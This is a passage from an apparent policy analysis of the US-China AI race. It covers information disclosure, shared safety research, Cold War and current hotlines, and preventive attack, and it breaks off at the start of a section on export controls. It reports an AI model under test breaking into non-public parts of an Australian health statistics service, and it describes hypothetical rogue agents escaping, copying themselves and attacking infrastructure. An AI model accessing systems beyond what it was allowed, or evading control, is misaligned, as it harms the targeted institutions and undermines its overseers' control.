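Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly instead. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that buildup. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, intensified the race by showing publicly that the two countries were close, and the United States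 launched its own satellite four months later.

These are single cases that the authors picked to fit their categories, and the missile race is mostly evidence about bluffing rather than silence. But it does show that without disclosure, rivals may badly misjudge each other and act on their mistakes.

### Seeing a rival's progress too late

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, information is valuable because it exposes cheating. Two firms start at the same level and develop no faster than safety research allows. Each knows its own progress immediately but sees its rival's only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its model. If either firm sees that the other has sped up, it races too. A firm that cheats can therefore race undetected for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it has built by then.

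If the risk of disaster is low, cheating pays however short the lag. If the risk is high, the firms can keep to the safe pace at any lag. Between the two cutoffs, there is a longest lag at which restraint still works. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and with a constant disaster rate whenever capability exceeds the safe limit, the paper's formulas give:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag that allows restraint | Lead a cheat could build in that time |
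|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The units of time are abstract, so these lags don't translate into months, but they can be compared with each other. When the disaster rate rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long. Prompt disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. The paper suggests shortening the lag with outside evaluators who work inside the labs, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

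The related model by Fudenberg and Koh has an exception, which arises when firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop. Faster news of a rival's stop then gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first. In their example, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, both firms could stop at once. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.6, restraint becomes possible again.

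With the example's other inputs, this reversal occurs only when each firm estimates its rival's willingness to stop at about 7% to 12%. This exception is narrow, but it means a modest improvement in visibility between very distrustful rivals could make things worse.

### Compute or capability

The three results conflict less than they seem to, because the racers learn different things. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, racers learn how strong a rival was at the start but can't respond to what it does later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms already know they started level, so disclosure can't alarm them by revealing that the race is close. It only shows whether the other firm is keeping to the safe pace. A real disclosure would usually reveal both how strong a rival is and whether it is keeping to that pace.

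A register of data centers would mainly show how strong each competitor is. Between the United States and China, it would probably show a wide gap, since the United States has five times as much compute by Segal's figures. Test scores for unreleased models could show a narrower gap, because Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average. If so, publishing compute would intensify the race less than publishing capabilities. Leading American labs may be much closer to each other in compute, so the same register might encourage them to cut corners. Rough estimates of compute are already public, though, so a register could have little effect in either case.

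Capability scores can also be falsely reassuring. During the pause that Gan models, the scores would not change, even as growing compute shortened the time the follower needed to catch up. Gan concludes that the visible gap is a poor measure of the time available to respond, which is a good reason to want figures on compute as well.

Companies have their own reason to withhold those figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, quotes Google's explanation for not publishing its training compute. Google says this figure, together with the model's size, architecture and data, could give competitors an idea of its approach. The objection is stronger for the compute used to train a single model than for a data center's total capacity, which reveals much less about method.

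Leaked methods speed up diffusion, which could do a lot of harm. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%, assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. A disclosure rule that increased diffusion would have the opposite effect. Publishing what a model can do is safer than publishing how it works, although rivals who see a demonstration still learn that something is possible.

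### The public or a regulator

Rivals don't see a confidential report to a regulator, so it avoids the main danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is that labs learn how close the race is. But it also can't reassure rivals that a lab is holding back. It helps only if the regulator acts on it, such as by ordering a lab to fix a problem or warning other labs about an accident.

A regulator that receives reports from several labs could also tell each of them whether the others have stayed below an agreed level of capability, without saying by how much. This would give the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* most of what they need while revealing less about who is ahead. American and Chinese labs have no common regulator, so an evaluator doing this for them would have to be acceptable to both governments.

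*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for public disclosure. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups can use what companies publish, which makes it more likely that someone will hold the companies to account. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it should take only modest extra work. But the report warns that transparency alone does not remedy any harm, and that publishing details of a vulnerability before it is fixed can cause new harm.

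### Before or after the race tightens

Emery-Xu and colleagues favor openness early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy near the end, citing the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply and caution declined.

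This advice is hard to follow, because a government would have to recognize when the race became decisive. The model assumes that everyone knows how decisive the race is. In practice, a country might wrongly think a small lead was about to decide the outcome, and end disclosure just when openness would have calmed its rival. Ending disclosure would also leave labs unable to monitor each other late in the race, when an undetected breach of restraint could be hardest to reverse.

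Voluntary disclosure may decline. Meta's score on the Transparency Index fell by 23 points between 2024 and 2025, partly because the company disclosed less about its new models. The drop shows how quickly a company can withdraw information that no law requires, though it does not show that competition was the cause.

A legal duty to report to a regulator avoids both problems. The reports continue if the race tightens, and the government can decide at each stage how much to publish. However, the reports may need to be more frequent than California's quarterly summaries, which might arrive only once during the most dangerous part of the race. That part lasts about three months in Gan's full-speed simulation.

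This is how the main forms of disclosure compare:

| Disclosure | Where it helps | Where it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, compute and internal capabilities, to a regulator | Most races, if the regulator can act | Races in which a rival could steal the reports |
| Safety incidents, to a regulator and then to other labs | Most races | Cases where the details help attackers |
| Total compute, to the public | Rivals far apart, or a race with much luck | Hostile near-equals in a decisive race |
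| Capabilities of unreleased models, to the public | Rivals willing to hold back if they can see each other | Hostile near-equals, or followers who learn what is possible |
| Training methods, to the public | Few races | Races in which the leader needs its lead to slow down safely |

Only the first two policies come close to being robust. Incident reports have a particular advantage because other labs can learn from them what can go wrong without learning much about who is winning. The effect of publishing capabilities or compute depends on the structure of the race, though publishing compute probably does less harm because rivals can already estimate it.

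## Does sharing safety research reduce the danger in every race?

Shared safety research can help a lab prevent accidents, which an incident report may not do. The case for sharing it with a rival country rests on self-interest. If an accident in a Chinese lab could hurt Americans, the United States gains when that lab becomes safer, even if the two governments agree on nothing else. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes this argument, provided the help does not also advance China's AI capabilities.

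### Sharing in a race and during a pause

Gan's simulations give some idea of how much sharing could achieve. They compare a follower that relies on its own safety research with one that also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the chances of catastrophe are:

| Policy of the leader | No sharing | Follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
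|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% |
| Longest pause that keeps the lead (12 months) | 94% | 47% |
| 7.7% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 90% | 35% |

Sharing without slowing down lowers the risk by five points, and so does pausing without sharing. Doing both lowers it by 52 points. A leader at full speed does too little safety research to have much to share. During a pause, the leader has more compute for safety and learns about 2.2 times as fast, by Gan's formula. The pause also slows the follower, because it has fewer new methods to copy.

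If the danger ends when the first country finishes, sharing safety research reduces the danger much less in a full-speed race. Even making the follower perfectly safe would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 80% to 75%, because most of the danger comes from the leader.

These figures may also overstate the benefit, because Gan's follower can't respond to safer methods by moving faster.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

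*Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. It can cancel part of a safety improvement, or even make the activity more dangerous than before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this in a race between two states to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon.

In each round, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. The leader can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster, which hurts both states. A state that waits may learn more, and one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

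In the paper's main example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it immediately. Above about 20%, neither does. A second example makes losing 60% as bad as a disaster. The table gives the overall chance that a race between a leader and a laggard ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules for the least dangerous equilibrium:

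| Risk from deploying the most powerful version | Losing is 30% as bad as a disaster | Losing is 60% as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 8% | 9% | 9% |

If shared research lowers the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15%, the overall chance of disaster in the middle column quadruples, because both states now deploy a version they used to avoid. Even lowering the risk to 5%, the minimum in this example, would leave the race slightly more dangerous than it was at 25%. In the last column, the states are hostile enough to deploy the most powerful version anyway, so any reduction in its risk makes the race safer.

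Sharing safety research increases the danger when fear of an accident is holding the racers back, and the research is good enough to overcome that fear but not good enough to offset the extra risks they then take. This is more likely when the rivals are only moderately hostile, and such rivals are also the most likely to agree to share.

The same thing can happen in the stag hunt described earlier, where the chance of catastrophe is 50% if anyone races and 10% if both countries pause. If shared research lowers the risk from racing to 30%, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Two countries that had been pausing would then race, and their risk would rise from 10% to 30%. If they had already been racing, the research would lower their risk from 50% to 30%.

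It is hard to say which case fits AI. Safer methods would probably reduce the danger from companies that already build the most capable systems they can, since those companies have little caution left to lose. Military AI may be different. Stafford and colleagues point out that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. Research that made such weapons somewhat more reliable could persuade governments to field them while they were still dangerous. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share their work until they can reduce the risk substantially, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

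Research that reveals a danger can instead make a race safer. Suppose both states think the most powerful version has a 15% risk when the true figure is 19%. If losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, they deploy that version, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Once they learn the true figure, they become more cautious and the chance falls to 10%. If losing is 60% as bad, they deploy it either way, so learning the true figure does no harm. This is a reason to share evidence of danger before partial solutions.

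### Sharing as part of an agreement

A country could also offer safety research only to a rival that keeps to a pause. Gan adds a term to the pause agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In a 36-month mutual pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6% if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If full-speed development would have taken 36 months instead of 18, the chance falls from 10.3% to 1.5%.

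Gan then applies the one-third cut to the agreement game, where the risk under mutual pausing falls from 10% to 6.8%. Because cooperation is worth more, each country has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Verifying the safety research would also cost something, but the agreement still lasts longer than before unless monitoring costs rise by more than 27%.

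This result depends on a country returning to its own, weaker safety program if it breaks the agreement. In practice, it would keep what it had learned, which would make racing safer as well. If the risks of racing also fell by a third, Gan's formulas would require a response window of 12.6 months. The leader has only 12 months at the start of the pause, so the agreement could not begin. Even a 9% cut in the risks of racing would cancel the extra time gained from matched research.

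If the agreement failed, the same knowledge would make a race less deadly, lowering the chance of catastrophe in the game from 40% to 27%. A government that expects a race therefore has more reason to share early than one that thinks a pause is achievable. The second government might prefer to share methods that are useful mainly during a pause, if it can find any.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

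In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader shares technical knowledge in return for the laggard's promise not to race. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard does no research of its own toward transformative AI. If either breaks the deal, both race. Accidents become less frequent because only the leader experiments and the laggard uses only designs the leader has tested.

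Paying the laggard to stay out would not work. The leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this. A single large payment would fail too, because the laggard could take the money and race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

Whether a sharing deal works depends on how far ahead the leader is. If ordinary AI discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind accepts a deal or gives up. If they are valuable enough that the laggard would always race without a deal, a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead, because a laggard only one behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead sees too little threat to keep sharing.

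Stafford and Trager compare this trade to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries help with civilian nuclear energy in return for not pursuing weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also explain some of that restraint, and critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

The trade seems less promising between the United States and China. It requires the laggard to let the leader reach transformative AI first, which would be hard for China to accept because it trails by only about seven months and fears domination. The trade might suit countries further behind, which have less chance of winning and more to gain from tested technology.

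### Nuclear safety as a precedent

The United States has considered helping several countries secure their nuclear weapons and materials, with mixed results. In the early 1960s, it shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material.

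The United States shared less with China and Pakistan. American and Chinese laboratories began working together in the 1990s, but the United States did not share permissive action links, and the exchange collapsed after allegations of Chinese spying. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its arsenal but again withheld the links.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) attributes such differences partly to the technology being shared. A government can describe a simple device in public, but sharing a complicated system requires hands-on help, which can expose secrets on both sides. That help therefore depends on experts who already trust each other, and goodwill between leaders is not enough to replace that trust.

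Those relationships can also weaken. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, but the nonprofit NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject. Unofficial experts met at the center in July 2026 to continue the discussion.

The nuclear cases are useful evidence of when rivals will share, but weaker evidence that sharing makes everyone safer, because it is hard to know whether a government with safer weapons then kept more of them ready to launch.

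### What rivals could share now

Bucknall and colleagues assess research topics by four dangers: joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. Some safety methods clearly raise the first danger. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both better behaved and more useful.

| Topic | Why rivals might share it | Main danger |
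|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Both sides are more likely to trust tools they built together | A partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat later |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | A government bends the standard to its own advantage |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing power | It makes joint experiments easier | A partner uses it to build more capable AI |
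| Tests for dangerous capabilities | They could give both sides evidence of danger | They may reveal secrets about weapons or defenses |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier topics. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make sabotage harder to hide. RAND likewise prefers risk management protocols and incident reporting to technical cooperation.

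Considering risk compensation leads to much the same choices as considering the four dangers, though it is not one of them. A common definition of an incident does little to make racing safer, and a report of a serious accident could make a rival more careful, so sharing these comes close to a robust policy. Sharing methods that make powerful systems safer to use is structure-dependent. It helps most when the recipient would go ahead anyway, and it can do harm when fear was holding the recipient back.

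Official exchanges between the United States and China in 2026 have mostly stayed within the safer topics. The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Neither step commits the countries to joint research.

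Researchers already work together more closely than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) discusses an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that had then been running for seven years. If Ding is right about trust between experts, these contacts are worth protecting even when they produce little that either government can use yet.

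## Do hotlines and other confidence-building measures work between rivals?

A crisis may leave two governments only hours to respond, too little time to build trust between experts, which takes years. A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or a conduct rule, that lowers the chance of misreading a rival without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed many during the Cold War, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to add one for AI incidents.

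James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a reason to expect limited results from hotlines and other confidence-building measures. Fearon asks why countries fight when they could have struck a bargain beforehand that left both better off. Sometimes each misjudges the other's strength or resolve, and each has a reason to bluff. At other times they face a *commitment problem*, in which a country that is growing stronger can't convince its rival that it won't exploit its strength later. A hotline can correct some misjudgments, but it can't make a country keep a promise.

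### Five Cold War measures

| Measure | What it required |
|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | A teletype link between Washington and Moscow, with prompt delivery of messages to each leader |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Warships stay clear of each other's formations and don't simulate attacks by aiming weapons; the two navies meet every year |
| Stockholm Document (1986) | 35 countries give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, invite observers to the larger ones and accept inspections at short notice |
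| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Each country staffs an office around the clock to exchange notifications |
| Missile launch notifications (1988) | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-based ballistic missile |

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in translation. The two governments opened a hotline the next summer. Its first serious use came in June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft toward it. Soviet commanders could have thought the planes were joining the war, so Johnson told Kosygin where they were going and why. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten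 military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The hotline mattered less in the October 1973 war. Leonid Brezhnev used it on October 23 to complain that Israel was violating a ceasefire. The more alarming message came through the Soviet ambassador the next night, raising the possibility that Soviet troops would go to Egypt alone. American officials chose to signal Moscow by raising the alert level of US forces around the world, including nuclear forces, instead of using the hotline. They did not tell Moscow about the alert first because they expected the Soviet Union to notice it.

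The Incidents at Sea Agreement has better evidence behind it. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers had scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days. Often-quoted US Navy figures show more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and around 40 a year in the early 1980s. The two figures may not cover quite the same kinds of incident, but John Lehman, the navy secretary, also said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than before the agreement. They remained less frequent even though relations had collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, which suggests that the decline didn't simply reflect better relations. The navies kept holding their annual meetings, even after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

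The agreement did not restrain a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988, when relations were much warmer, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage.

The Stockholm rules replaced a weaker set from 1975. In 1981, the Soviet Union held an exercise with about 100,000 troops near Poland without disclosing some details that the older rules called for. Under the Stockholm rules, a country could not refuse an inspection, and Americans inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. It is hard to tell whether the Stockholm rules prevented anything, because the Warsaw Pact fell apart a few years later. In February 2022, Ukraine used the successor to these rules to formally ask Russia to explain the troops on its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks.

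Launch notifications and the centers that transmit them have survived worse relations than the other measures ever faced. In 2023, Russia stopped sending the notifications required by the New START treaty but said it would keep to the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, it warned the United States through the centers about 30 minutes before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. The 1988 agreement doesn't cover that type of missile, so Russia seems to have sent the warning for its own safety, to keep the launch from being mistaken for a nuclear strike.

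A notification also has to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

### Which came first, the measures or the calm?

Marie-France Desjardins argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) that governments sign such measures when relations are already improving, and that supporters then credit the measures with the calm that follows. The dates fit her argument, since the hotline came in the thaw after the Cuban crisis, the naval agreement during détente, and the last three under Mikhail Gorbachev.

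Most studies also look only at measures that governments signed. Countries tend to sign agreements they expect to keep easily, so a good record of compliance may show only that the rules were undemanding. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights, so nobody knows how the flights would have affected the arms race. A government planning a surprise attack has no reason to sign, unless it wants to deceive its rival.

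American experience with China supports the skeptics. According to War on the Rocks, the two countries agreed in 1998 to set up a presidential phone link and hold regular maritime talks, and in 2008 to set up a phone link between their defense ministries. But when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for days. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for hours. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

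China also withholds these contacts in protest. In August 2022, it canceled several military dialogues over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Even conduct rules like those of 1972 have not worked as well with China. In 2014 and 2015, the United States and China agreed on voluntary rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to fall 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after President Biden met Xi that November and military talks resumed. The rules had stayed the same, so the improvement probably came from politics.

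American officials report that some in Beijing see crisis rules as a seat belt for a speeding driver, because they make it safer for the US military to operate close to China. The same worry about risk compensation came up with shared safety research. If the worry is sincere, more American enthusiasm for hotlines will not get Chinese officers to answer them.

The skeptical case doesn't explain why the naval agreement held during the worst years of the early 1980s, or why launch notifications continue during a war in Europe. Both measures are routine, and officers or technicians handle them without waiting for a political leader to decide whether to talk. Both also protect the country that complies, since no country that wants to avoid a fight benefits from a collision or a misread launch.

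### What an AI channel would carry

OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The incident was one of several break-ins that year by models under test at American companies.

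Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese health agency instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to a leading American AI company and had to decide whether it was an accident or espionage that the company would later call an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts and may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack.

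American officials would have the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues ran a RAND exercise about a fictional robot insurgency four times, with different participants playing the president's senior advisers. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, but when the players first learned of it, nobody could tell who was responsible. They might have learned from a call to Beijing that China was under attack too.

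These are the main kinds of message that an AI channel could carry:

| Event | Message | Why the rival might believe it |
|---|---|---|
| One country's agent escapes and enters the other's systems | The agent is ours, this was an accident, and here is how to stop it | The rival can try the method and see whether it works |
| A military AI system malfunctions near the rival's forces | Whatever it is doing, we did not order it | The rival can watch whether other forces move |
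| Criminals steal a powerful model | A warning, with details of what the model can do | Both countries want to stop the thieves |
| A country suspects the other of an attack | A request for an explanation | A denial helps only if evidence comes with it |
| A rumor spreads that one country has reached superintelligence | A denial | There is little reason, since a country that had reached it might deny it too |

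Lawfare gives the military example of a drone that loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. This incident would resemble the *Liberty* case, in which Johnson explained a movement that looked threatening. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal that predates the September agreement, adds the examples of stolen models and attacks on infrastructure in several countries at once.

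A made-up example shows how the content of a message affects how much it should reassure a rival. Suppose China finds an American agent in its power grid and thinks there is a 30% chance it is an attack. If the United States would deny an attack as readily as it would report an accident, a denial should leave China's estimate at 30%. Now suppose the message has to include a working way to shut the agent down, which the United States would send in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Receiving that message should lower China's estimate to about 5%.

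The same channel makes silence more alarming. With those figures, if no message comes, the estimated chance of an attack rises from 30% to 79%. That estimate assumes the US government would know about any accident. If it learns of only half of all accidents in time, silence should raise the estimate to 41%. A Chinese official who wrongly assumed that Washington would learn of every accident at its AI companies would put the chance of an attack at nearly twice the justified level.

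A hotline between Washington and Beijing is of little use until the US government learns of an incident, and the company involved usually knows first. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the state, and shortens the deadline to 24 hours only if lives are in imminent danger.

### US–China channels in December 2026

| Channel | Agreed | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential phone link | 1998 | In place |
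| Military maritime talks | 1998 | China canceled them in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |
| Defense telephone link | 2008 | In place, but Chinese officials have not always answered |
| New military-to-military channels | November 2025 | The two sides planned a memorandum on crisis communications |
| AI incident channel | September 2026 | Neither government appears to have said that it is running |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart agreed in Malaysia on the new military channels, according to Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025). The September 2026 summit in Washington produced the memorandum and the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that China's one-page statement gave few details.

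The two governments describe the AI channel slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's reference to "SI incidents," for super intelligence, and the Chinese text's reference to "AI incidents." Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a direct way to send alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of November 17, though, EconoTimes found nothing public on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either country should do after an alert.

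These gaps matter more than the equipment. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the older hotlines fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. For example, a general who answers the defense line may not know what a stolen model can do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that an endorsement by the leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize a response.

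People also disagree about what the wider dialogue is for. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on both countries' AI, while the industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the talks could at least set up a mechanism for managing crises. The Cold War record supports starting with the mechanism, since the measures that lasted required very little. But a crisis mechanism wouldn't address the reasons for racing, and officials could point to it as progress while the race continues.

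### Preventive attack

Some AI crises would involve no misunderstanding. In what Fearon calls a commitment problem, a country might correctly see that its rival was about to gain a lasting advantage, and attack to prevent it.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study when AGI could lead to such an attack. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The decision depends on four things:

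- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well an attack, or some other preventive step, would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

The danger of war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly, so the country in the lead may be more dangerous than the one behind.

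War games give the laggard more options. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and AI companies. According to the game's developers, governments that feel they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action before the leader can deploy transformative AI. Players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start, so the game probably overstates how often this would happen. But it does show that people in the laggard's position think of attacking even when no theory has suggested it to them.

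In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which RAND summarizes, Burdette and three RAND colleagues are also fairly calm about the risk. One of the six ways is preventive war, and another is that a country strengthened by AI sees new opportunities for aggression. A hotline would do nothing about that either.

A channel could affect the first of the four factors if the fear rested on a false rumor. Regular contact might also make conflict seem less inevitable. The success and the cost of an attack depend mostly on the target. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes RAND's suggested remedy in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, which is to spread data centers out, harden them and build spares so that no single strike could stop a country's progress. Data centers are already military targets, since Iran bombed two Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026.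 But dispersal would make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would find many small sites harder to count than a few large ones.

Clark also infers from the study that the more seriously leaders take AGI, the more tempted they may be to attack. Officials who use a channel to convince a rival that AI is dangerous might therefore also convince it that AI is worth fighting over. A warning about a specific accident, such as an escaped agent, carries less of this risk than a general claim about how powerful the next model will be.

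*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence policy in which any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect preventive sabotage by its rivals. An incident channel would be more important under this policy, but messages sent through it would be harder to believe. Every fire or failed training run at a large data center would look like possible sabotage, and a rival would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty.

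The speed of progress limits what a rival can do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if the final advance takes months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. It could use that time to plan a preventive strike, but also to talk. A sudden breakthrough could leave a rival no time for either.

### Where a call would not help

A channel can't stop a deliberate attack. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel on October 31, 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. By then, the hacking and leaking of Democratic Party emails had been going on for months. The message may have discouraged an attack on voting systems, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Russia planned one.

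Some crises will also move too fast for officials. A Lawfare article describes a scenario in which an advanced AI in a third country makes money on stock markets and tries to enter systems linked to infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to act together, whereas the leaders in 1967 had hours between important messages. An AI agent can copy itself or move to another network before an interpreter finds the right official.

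The November agreement on human control of major military operations, which AsiaOne reported, could help a little, since neither country should then retaliate at machine speed. But it wouldn't slow the agent. To do that, the two countries would need to agree in advance on measures such as a shared format for describing an agent's behavior and authority for technical staff to exchange shutdown instructions without asking a minister.

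A channel also adds little when a country merely says what it intends to do. In the stag hunt described earlier, even a country that plans to race would promise to pause, because it does better if its rival pauses. The economist Robert Aumann made this objection to unenforced promises in 1990. Gary Charness tested it with real players ten years later and found that those who could announce their choice in advance cooperated far more often anyway. But his players risked only small sums, and a government that feared domination by a rival would probably want evidence of the pause.

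An AI incident channel comes close to a robust policy for accidents. It costs little, and it can prevent a misreading whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and whether the rivals are nearly equal or one clearly leads. It mostly goes unused in a race where one country attacks on purpose or everything happens within minutes. It does harm if a country trusts a false message or reads too much into silence, but officials can reduce both risks by demanding evidence and by learning how much the other government knows about its own labs.

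It is easier to find out whether anyone would answer. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature. A similar routine between American and Chinese technical staff would reveal nothing about either country's models, and a missed reply would expose an unattended line when little was at stake.

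## When do chip export controls help, and when do they backfire?

The United States uses chip export controls to slow China's AI development. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US license to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

### The rules so far

| Date | Change |
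|---|---|
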